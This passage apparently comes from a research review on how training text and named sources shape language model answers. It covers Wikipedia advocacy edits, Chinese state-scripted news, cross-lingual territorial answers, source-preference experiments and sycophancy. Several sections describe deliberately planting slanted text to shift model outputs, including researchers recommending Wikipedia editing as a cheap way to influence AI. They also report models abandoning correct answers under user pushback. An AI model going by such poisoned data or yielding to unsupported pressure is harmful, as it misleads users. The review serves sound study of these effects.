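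A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can translate the activity at each layer into a rough prediction of the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the model with conflicting biographies and the comparison model without them both became steadily more certain of their answers until about layer 40. After that, the comparison model continued to grow more certain, while the model with conflicting biographies became less certain as a second university gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict in their final layers.

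The researchers then tried to change the answer by adjusting attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. They found the 30 heads that contributed most to the rival university and made their output five times stronger. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The rival fact was therefore still available in the model even when it wasn't the output.

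There was no sign of a common mechanism for judging between the two facts. Few heads were important across many conflicts, and intervening on them usually failed to change the answer. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve the rival facts and that the circuit the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer. If so, the answer depends on how strongly training stored each version and how closely the question matches it, rather than on a judgment about the sources at the time of answering.

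The evidence is weaker for questions about real people and events, where strengthening the selected heads switched the answer in only 48% to 78% of cases, perhaps because these names appear in many other places in the original training text. The method is also less reliable in early layers, and the team examined only attention heads, although other components help store facts. Conflicts from pretraining may also be arranged differently from the ones studied, which came from fine-tuning.

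Churina and colleagues also found the change concentrated in late layers. They took a model that had switched to a false answer and replaced some of its internal activity with activity from the original model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but it worked less well when the model favoured the falsehood more strongly.

### Articles that describe a fringe claim and reject it

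An encyclopedia has to describe a fringe claim to explain what is wrong with it. The experiments with warnings suggest that where the rejection appears could matter. If an article on homeopathy opens by calling it pseudoscience and a later section states that "water retains a memory of the substance", a person will usually read that sentence in light of the opening, but a model might learn it as a fact about water. Writing "There is no evidence that water retains a memory of the substance" should be safer, and the sentence would keep its meaning if another site quoted it alone. A banner above the article would help least, since many cleaning scripts delete banners before training.

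This inference comes from experiments on invented documents, not encyclopedia articles. Slocum and colleagues' documents were written to support a false claim, with a warning added at the top, whereas an encyclopedia article on a fringe claim usually argues against it throughout. A phrase such as "supporters say" neither asserts nor denies a claim, and its effect may differ from that of doing either.

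The effect may be weaker in full pretraining for several reasons. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about a single claim before a model adopted it, while a developer may train on one Wikipedia article only a few times. A large corpus also contains many other pages that give the accepted view without any warning, and training on them penalises a model for predicting the fringe claim everywhere. With enough examples of claims and refutations, a model may also learn what a rejection implies for the rest of a document, which a short round of fine-tuning on one claim does little to teach.

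Finished chatbots seem to handle some well-known myths better than people do. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested models on myths such as the claim that people are either left-brained or right-brained, which appear online alongside their refutations. This is evidence against the idea that models believe whatever false claims their training text describes. But post-training may have corrected the answers, so the result is weaker evidence of what the models learned from the refutations themselves.

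Famous myths are also the easiest cases, because so many pages reject them. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, warnings failed on plausible claims that the model had little reason to doubt. A forged document about a village massacre, or an invented quotation from a minor politician, would be closer to those claims. An encyclopedia may hold the only detailed account of such a forgery. If its article repeats the false story for several paragraphs before exposing it, little else in the corpus may stop a model from learning the story as fact.

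## What encyclopedia text does to answers on contested topics

Researchers know exactly where a model learned a claim when they invent the documents it learns from. A real encyclopedia article is harder to study, because other pages repeat its claims and nobody outside a company can retrain its chatbot without the article. Researchers have instead added text to small models, compared programs built on different encyclopedias, and looked for patterns in chatbots' answers. Adding text gives the best evidence of cause and effect, although the models in those experiments are the least like a commercial chatbot.

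### Edits about animal welfare

Pro-Animal Wikipedians is a small group of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. They have made 125 edits on 115 pages. The edits comply with Wikipedia's rules, but their purpose is to give animal welfare more prominence. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) ran three experiments on how this text affects language models.

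In one experiment, the researchers calculated the gradient that each of 72 passages would produce in training Llama 3.1 8B, without training the model. Half the passages came from the volunteers' edits and half from other parts of the same articles. For each question, the researchers ranked the passages by how closely their gradients aligned with the question's gradient. The edits filled 68% of the top five places on 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is. On 90 other questions about the same organisations, they filled 52%, about what chance would give. The other passages covered matters such as finances and store locations, so any text about animal welfare might have ranked as high as the edits.

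In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then estimated how much the loss on each question would have risen if the model had trained without a given passage. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for animal welfare questions were edits, compared with four to six of the top ten for other questions. But on average, leaving out an edit raised the loss on animal welfare questions by only 0.003 to 0.004 more than leaving out a random passage. The most influential edits tended to give dates and details, such as a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens.

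Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the edits and another on the random passages. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

| Extra training | Perplexity on the edits | Perplexity on the random passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

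Brazilek and colleagues call the test text "held-out" in their abstract, but in their methods section they describe testing the models on the training passages. If so, the table mostly measures whether the models can repeat those passages. It doesn't show that a model trusts them or would use them in a related answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot tells its users.

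The training also differed greatly from ordinary pretraining. The edits made up half of the documents, stood apart from the articles around them, and came last in training. In a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the 125 edits would make up about 1.5 parts in 100 million if they averaged 200 tokens each and appeared nine times.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would shrink only two- to fivefold in a leading model, because developers repeat Wikipedia in training and other sites report the same facts. But their calculation compares the sizes of two pretraining corpora, whereas they measured the effect in a fine-tuning set of 236 passages. Coverage on other sites also weakens their argument, because if the trade press has already reported that a supermarket broke a promise, a model can learn this without the Wikipedia edit.

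The researchers disclose an interest in the result. Gnauck belongs to Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and Brazilek works for a group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. The researchers also recommend Wikipedia editing to advocates as a way to influence AI with few resources.

In a follow-up, *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) give another reason to discount the perplexity test. When they compared training passages with nearly the same animal welfare vocabulary, the differences in perplexity almost disappeared. The models had been learning the words used to discuss animal welfare rather than a position on it.

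Brazilek and Dunn wrote 50 questions about animals, each with two possible endings that share most of their vocabulary. One ending favours the animals, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on sets of 100 short passages that differed in one feature of style. Moral terms such as "cruelty" and confident assertions moved Llama, the smaller model, towards the pro-animal ending, compared with passages that lacked them. Hedged claims and concrete description moved it the other way. Most effects had the same direction in Mistral, but the effect of confident assertion was 0.01 on the study's scale, compared with 0.19 in Llama. Before this training, both models preferred the pro-animal ending on 48 of the 50 questions, and most of the training sets weakened that preference in Llama.

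Wikipedia's neutrality rule keeps out much of the wording that had the most effect. A model trained on edits that follow the rule may therefore learn which companies have faced criticism without giving answers that are more sympathetic to the critics.

### News from a government script

The best evidence that slanted text changes a model's answers comes from news. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers to publish. They further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy learned from scripted articles, another from unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third from ordinary web pages. The copies then received the same English-language training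 as assistants and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable to the government.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is, but the one trained on scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared when questions were in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

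In this model, the extra text caused the change. Scripted and unscripted news covered similar topics, so the comparison between them suggests that the scripts' wording also mattered. But the model was trained on the articles last, which probably increased their influence, and it had little earlier Chinese text to contradict them.

To see how much of this material reaches ordinary training data, the team searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected for an official news app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so much of the text had apparently spread through copying.

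The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one. This ratio would be much smaller for a model whose developers add Wikipedia separately, because the corpus contained only about 76,000 pages from Chinese Wikipedia, which had roughly a million articles in 2019. Adding one copy of each article would cut the ratio to about three to one, and adding three copies would bring it close to even.

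To test whether commercial models had been trained on these articles, the researchers gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other web pages. The articles, or copies of them, were therefore probably in the models' training data.

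### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), the most direct comparison of two encyclopedias, predates today's chatbots. It compares word embeddings trained with the same method on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. Developers at the time often represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

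Baidu reviews every edit to its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, before publication and requires editors to register under their real names. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests, the site returned an error. Chinese Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous, but China has blocked it since 2015. In 2019 it was one-sixteenth the size of Baidu Baike.

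For a word t, such as "democracy", the researchers calculated:

score(t) = average of cos(t, p) over positive words p − average of cos(t, q) over negative words q

The cosine is higher when two words appear in more similar contexts, so a high score means the encyclopedia uses t much as it uses words of praise. The table gives the difference between the two encyclopedias in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. A positive number means Baidu Baike is more favourable.

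| Subject | Words for stability and prosperity, against chaos and decline | General words of praise, against criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 |
| People the party praises | +0.59 | +1.17 |
| Social control | +0.70 | +0.68 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | +0.06 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | +0.50 |

Embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, a government newspaper, differed from Chinese Wikipedia's in broadly the same way as Baidu Baike's did. The contradictory results for people the Chinese Communist Party denounces may reflect thin coverage on Baidu Baike. Two-thirds of the 18 people had more links from other pages on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is smaller.

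Yang and Roberts then trained several types of program to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained each type on the same labelled headlines and changed only the embeddings. The most accurate type was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia embeddings, so the problem was hard to see from overall accuracy. But the two versions made different mistakes. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A human reader and a program with Wikipedia embeddings rated it positive, while the same program with Baidu Baike embeddings rated it negative. On headlines about freedom, the average difference between the two versions' ratings was 0.13 on the rating scale for the simplest type of program and 0.04 for the most accurate.

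The choice of encyclopedia caused these differences, because nothing else in the headline test varied. But the two encyclopedias differ in authors, size and coverage as well as censorship, so the test doesn't show that censorship was the reason. It also doesn't show how a current language model would behave. An embedding of this kind represents a word with the same numbers in every sentence, whereas a current model uses the whole sentence and may have trained on both encyclopedias.

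### The same question in another language

If a model's answers depend on its training text, they may also depend on the language of the question, because each language has its own encyclopedia, newspapers and censors. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was not. With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

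The team also studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and again with the newest models available at publication. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways besides their news media.

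Territorial disputes allow a simpler test, because the answer is the name of a country. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) wrote 726 questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and the languages of the countries that claim them. In one of their examples, a model assigned Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of Africa, to Spain in Spanish and English but to Morocco in Arabic. The largest GPT-3 model gave the same country in 63% of comparisons between two languages, compared with 43.5% for random guessing.

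The language of a question can change a model's answer on a contested topic, but not always in favor of that language's speakers. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands to China when asked in Chinese. It assigned them to Vietnam when asked in English, Vietnamese, Malay or Tagalog, although Malaysia and the Philippines have their own claims. After the system retrieved documents in English, its answer in Chinese also changed to Vietnam, even though most of those documents took no side.

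Models' answers to ordinary factual questions also vary by language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports the results of repeatedly asking four models questions in different languages and measuring the distance between each model's answers in two languages, where zero means the answers were distributed identically. The average distance was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was also larger for people's occupations (0.41) than for capitals (0.13). A difference between a model's Korean and Japanese answers about the Liancourt Rocks is therefore weak evidence of national bias unless it exceeds the usual difference between answers in those languages.

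None of these tests shows whether an answer matches the Wikipedia edition in the language of the question. The answer key for the territorial questions comes from English Wikipedia's list of disputes, so an Arabic answer can disagree with the key whether or not it agrees with Arabic Wikipedia. Databases can be equally one-sided. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that Wikidata lists Loaita Cay, one of the Spratlys, under Vietnam alone. A corpus that turns Wikidata entries into sentences, as Common Corpus does, could present that listing to a model as fact.

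*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how five Wikipedia editions cover three events in Romanian history, including the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940. It describes how the same event can appear as a heroic defence in one edition and as a failed rebellion or a justified annexation in another.

The closest test of whether answers follow these differences puts the articles in the prompt. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali article on the same subject. They asked each question in both languages, about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger models, including GPT-5.5, usually found it in the other article, whichever language the question used. The three smaller models were 12 to 18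 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the question was in English than when it was in the other language.

The researchers then changed the fact in the English article so that the two articles conflicted. The models' answers tended strongly to follow the article in the language of the question. A French speaker and an English speaker could therefore get different answers from the same two articles because of the language they asked in, since nothing else changed. The conflicts were artificial changes to names, dates and other details, whereas real editions also disagree about emphasis and blame. Fine-tuning reduced the models' preference for the article in the question's language by up to 61.5%, so the preference isn't an unavoidable result of uneven training data.

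Documents from outside Wikipedia can widen the difference between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used the territorial questions to test four older models with documents from Wikipedia or from state media. State media here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. Fetching Wikipedia articles raised agreement with the answer key in seven of eight settings. Fetching state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. This comparison favors Wikipedia, since the answer key comes from it.

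English-language state media, which governments aim at foreign readers, made the answers differ most across languages. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Command R each question with English articles from the country whose language the question was in. The models then agreed with the key more than twice as often when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory as when asked in the languages of rival claimants. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but did not bring them closer to the key.

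### Subjects with few documents

On an obscure subject, a model may have only one account to learn from, or too few mentions to learn anything. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured the second problem by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more such documents existed, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence for this. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

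*Head-to-Tail* (2023) reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B became steadily less accurate as subjects became more obscure. Even on popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly. Current models know far more, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that larger models still fail on rare, local and time-dependent facts. Supplying a relevant document reduces the problem, as the 2022 paper found with early retrieval systems. This is consistent with Ki and colleagues' finding that larger models succeeded when only one article contained the fact.

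A document count includes mirrors and false claims, and a subject with few other documents leaves little to correct a mistake.

Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web corpus, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied slightly under 60% of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian, but none in Norwegian Nynorsk, where independent state media supplied 7.7% of all pages.

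The figure for Chinese was 0.2%, far below Waight and colleagues' 1.64%. The studies used different corpora, but the main reason is probably that Li's team counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight's team also counted copies elsewhere. In Waight's study, 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, which is also about 0.2% of the corpus.

The mix of state media in web crawls can change without governments publishing more. In English crawls, outlets that are under government control today supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the crawlers. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change matters most for subjects that few other sites cover.

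Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. The captured Croatian Wikipedia met some of these conditions. At least one developer has tried to correct for this kind of imbalance. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian web pages on certain topics, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views and leaves the state's position over-represented.

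### From an edit to a chatbot's answer

There is good evidence that added text can change a small model's answers, and that the language of a question can change a commercial model's answers. It is less certain that training text explains why commercial models answer differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues' experiment and the evidence that these models have memorised state media both make this plausible, but post-training can also change how a model describes a government. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the team's questions, and both its training data and its developer's later choices could have contributed.

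None of these studies follows a passage from an edit war, or a fringe claim in an article, through a snapshot and a training run to a deployed model's answer. The animal welfare experiments use real edits but measure a small model's predictions. Waight and colleagues measure answers, but their text comes from newspapers.

Some anecdotes describe faster effects. Beutler Ink's *Researchers pursue link between Wikipedia and AI* reports that a photograph of the reporter Maxwell Zeff replaced the one of Evan Spiegel in Spiegel's Wikipedia article. Within 48 hours, AI products were showing Zeff's picture when he searched for Spiegel. That is too soon for a new pretraining run, so the products probably fetched the picture from Wikipedia or a search engine.

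Wikipedia's edit history would allow a better test. Researchers could take two versions of an article from an edit war, train two otherwise identical models, each on a corpus containing one of the versions, and ask both models related questions. With commercial models, they could only compare versions trained before and after a change to an article. News reports often prompt both the edit and other new pages about the subject, so the newer model might have changed its answer anyway. A hoax that began on Wikipedia would be easier to trace because the claim had no earlier source, although the model might still have learned it from a site that copied the article.

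## Which named sources models prefer when answering

Most training text reaches a model without its source's name. But when a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds usually enter the prompt with a name or web address, and the model may favour a page because of that label. Researchers can test this more easily than the effects of training, because they can change the label and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

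### A score for the effect of a name

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They used facts about 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things to keep the models' own knowledge from affecting the results. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. For example, one description might give a concert hall 250 seats and the other 280. Both were plain tables, so neither had the formal style that models tend to favour in training.

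The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model saw both tables and chose between the two answers, and the researchers calculated:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A) is the model's probability for the answer in table A, divided by its total probability for both answers. Suppose table A lists 250 seats and table B lists 280, and the model gives 250 a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source. If table A then carries the name of a government agency and table B a social media user's handle, and the probability rises to 0.70, the score is 18 percentage points in the agency's favour. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders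 and averaged the two scores. If the probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58 in the reversed order, the score for that order would be 14 points and the average would be 16.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to a fact without one. Government agencies ranked highest overall, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

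Having a source may matter more than which source it is. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, naming a government agency as the source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source, but only 3.4 points against one attributed to a social media user.

Eleven models still ranked the sources in the same order when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most of them rarely chose it, although nothing else in the prompt could settle the conflict. Qwen2.5 32B used it most, giving it an average probability of 59% without sources and 46% with them.

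### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media users, and varied how often the users' table appeared.

| How the social media side appeared | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

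When the table from social media appeared twice, every model switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a copy from someone else. Putting two names above one table had little effect, even though it does add a second source. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. A table shown twice without a source also beat a table shown once with a source.

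A chatbot that retrieves a Wikipedia article and two mirrors of an older version could make the same mistake. The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to be influenced by repetition. This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. The training minimised:

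L = 0.2 × D(T(u) ‖ S(u)) + 0.8 × D(T(u) ‖ S(r))

T is the original model's set of answer probabilities and S is the copy's. The prompt u shows each table once, and r repeats one of them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the copy when repetition changes its answer.

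The training used 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals. The test used new facts and two types of source that were not in the training, government agencies and social media users. The copy was also told to consider credibility, so the results below come from the training and the instruction together.

| Points on the preference score | Government against no source | Government against a social media user |
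|---|---|---|
| Preference for government, original model | 29.6 | 3.4 |
| Preference for government, trained copy | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repeating the other side, original model | 45.9 | 33.2 |
| Effect of repeating the other side, trained copy | 9.6 | 7.2 |

In the trained copy, the effect of repetition was 79.2% smaller in the first comparison and 78.3% smaller in the second. The copy kept 72.5% of the original preference in the first comparison, and its preference grew in the second. In the original model, subtracting the effect of repetition from the preference leaves the government side about 16 points behind a table with no source and 30 points behind a social media user. In the trained copy, the government side stays ahead by about 12 and 2 points, respectively.

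This result comes from one small model and exact copies. The researchers point out that deleting the duplicates would have solved the problem in this simple case. In real search results, mirrors differ slightly and some pages agree for good reasons. A model that learned to ignore all agreement would throw away useful evidence, and nobody yet knows how this training would work on such pages.

### Real newspapers and journals

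Tests with invented sources can show how a model judges a type of source, but not what it has learned about a particular one, such as the BBC or *The Lancet*. Khan, Amani and colleagues tested 12 mostly small models from 2024 and 2025 on real news outlets, research journals and conferences, and shopping sites (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They asked each model directly which of two news outlets had higher journalistic standards. They also tested its preferences indirectly, by showing it two versions of the same news story under different outlets' names and asking which it would publish. In both tests, they compared every pair of outlets and calculated how often the model chose each one.

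A model with no preferences would choose each outlet about half the time, so the standard deviation in how often it chooses each outlet measures how strong its preferences are. On American news outlets, the standard deviation for GPT-4.1 Mini was 29 points in the direct test and 18 in the indirect test, compared with 7 and 11 for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets similarly, and the small models with weak preferences agreed less with the others.

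Asking a chatbot whether it trusts Wikipedia is a poor test of whether its answers favor Wikipedia, because a model's stated preferences can differ from those in its answers. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the match between the direct and indirect rankings varied widely. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models outright which source was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and comparison. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the one in the model's answers but was stronger, while in 38 it pointed the opposite way.

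The models mostly treated an outlet's name and its web address alike, except when a label looked unlike the name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Its ordinary web address caused no such drop. The researchers warn that this reliance on appearance could help impostors, since a fake site needs only a name that resembles a trusted one.

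Some preferences varied by subject, as they should when a source is more reliable on some subjects than others. When choosing papers for a university seminar, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Preferences among news outlets changed less with the subject, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

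Credentials had less consistent effects. All the models favoured journals with a higher citation index, but they differed in whether they favoured sources with a large social media following. Their preferences could also change depending on whether a source's age was given as "established in" a particular year or as a number of years.

For each of 3,855 news events, the team also used three real articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the outlets' names were shown. When the team swapped the names between articles, right-leaning articles did better under a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models to set aside preconceptions about the outlets had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference. The experiment did not measure the outlets' accuracy, which would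 determine whether they deserve this advantage.

### Agents that choose from search results

Pages in a real search differ in content as well as source, so a model may choose a site because its pages are better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of source and content in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They tested 12 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The models wrote their own search queries and chose from up to ten results, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address.

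A separate language model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the lists so that each result appeared once in every position. From these comparisons they estimated a score for each site, where +10 means that a model would select the site's results 10 percentage points more often than an average site's. The table gives the range of scores across the 12 models for some of the sites that appeared most often in searches for papers.

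| Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology | +16 | +47 |
| US National Institutes of Health | +2 | +21 |
| ResearchGate, a network where researchers share papers | −11 | +19 |
| Medium, a blogging site | −26 | −5 |
| Reddit | −38 | −21 |

The models mostly favoured the same sites. Among the 20 most common sites in each of the three areas, most models shared a clear preference for or against 32. For 27 of those, every model's score was in the same direction.

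Models could choose a worse result when it came from a site they preferred. The researchers looked at pairs where one result met one more requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the typical model chose the worse one 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

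These figures alone can't show that the source's name was responsible, because a Reddit thread that mentions the right paper may meet the same listed requirements as the paper itself and still be less useful. So the team also swapped the web addresses of paired results without changing their text. If addresses had no effect, a result would win half the time under the preferred site's address. Instead, it won 54% to 61% of the time for papers and 60% to 82% for products. The name clearly affects the choice, though the effect is fairly modest for papers.

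Models also used a site's reputation to guess missing information. One model had to find a shirt under $50, and neither result gave a price. It chose the one from Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing". In a test of five models, adding the same suitable price to both products made the models choose the preferred site less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling them that the web address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect. Models may also rely on a site's reputation when a page gives no evidence for a claim, although these tests only covered shopping.

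### Where Wikipedia would rank

None of these three studies ranks Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues included no encyclopedias among their source types, and Khan and colleagues tested only news, research and shopping. Song and colleagues published full scores for the 20 most common sites in each area. Wikipedia was not among them, which is unsurprising because the searches were for hotels, products and papers.

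The findings give some reason to expect models to rank Wikipedia highly, because it is famous and models favour popular sources. But Wikipedia is an institution whose articles are written by mostly anonymous individuals, so it shares traits with sources near both ends of Schuster and colleagues' ranking. Models would probably treat "Wikipedia" and "en.wikipedia.org" alike. A new site with a similar name, such as Grokipedia, might inherit some of this preference, though the studies did not test this.

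Wikipedia covers every subject, as general newspapers do. If models treat it the way they treat news outlets, they may give it about as much weight on the periodic table as on a border dispute.

### Where the preferences come from

Khan and colleagues leave open whether these preferences come from pretraining or post-training. They tested one simple explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Counts from ten large training corpora did not support it. Fox News ranked low despite appearing with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high.

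In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models to find the stage at which preferences appear. The versions came from five lines of development, each running from a base model to a finished assistant. The sources were speakers rather than publications. Before a multiple-choice question, the prompt might state that a professor who specialises in the topic said the answer was B, or that a stranger who is nearly always wrong said so.

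Counting how often the answer changes would mislead here, because post-training makes models much firmer in their answers. The researchers instead measured how far a claim moved the probabilities:

push = log(p₀(own) / p₀(suggested)) − log(p(own) / p(suggested))

Here p₀ is the probability without the claim and p is the probability with it. "Own" is the answer the model gives unprompted, and "suggested" is the answer the speaker names. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.10, a ratio of 8 to 1. After the professor's claim, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, a ratio of 2 to 1. The push is log 8 − log 2, or 1.39. If a finished assistant starts at 98 to 1, the same push leaves it at 24.5 to 1. The assistant looks far less open to influence because it still strongly favors its own answer, but the professor's claim carried just as much weight.

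By this measure, the ranking of speakers was already present in the base models. The team made ten comparisons, such as the professor against the unreliable stranger, on four sets of questions. The base model and the finished model trained from it agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. The ranking is not entirely sensible, since a user who insisted on an answer generally moved the models more than the professor did.

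The researchers also used a sentence that named an option without endorsing it, to separate trust in the speaker from the effect of seeing an answer. This sentence had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had roughly the same effect as this sentence, while the professor's claim multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a further 2.7 or so.

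After post-training, models in every line began to give slightly less weight to the unreliable stranger. How much extra weight they gave the professor depended on the developer's methods. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this extra weight grew to between two and four units, which multiplies the odds by roughly 7 to 55. In the models built on Llama 3.1, it ended up about the same as before post-training.

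Even with the discount, a speaker's suggestion never made an answer less likely. A calibrated model would be less likely to give an answer if someone who is almost always wrong suggested it. Flagging a source as unreliable in a prompt may therefore have less effect than one would hope.

Post-training had a clearer effect on how models responded to objections. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models the team could test mostly kept the answer, while the post-trained versions gave it up more often. So a user's doubts can override an answer the model took from a good source.

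Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion weights, but versions with up to 72 billion gave similar results for the push. The study is good evidence that pretraining teaches a rough ranking of speakers, probably because web text already reflects whom people believe. It can't show when a model comes to prefer one newspaper to another. Khan and colleagues found that two assistants built from the same Llama base had very different preferences among real sources, so post-training must affect these preferences too.

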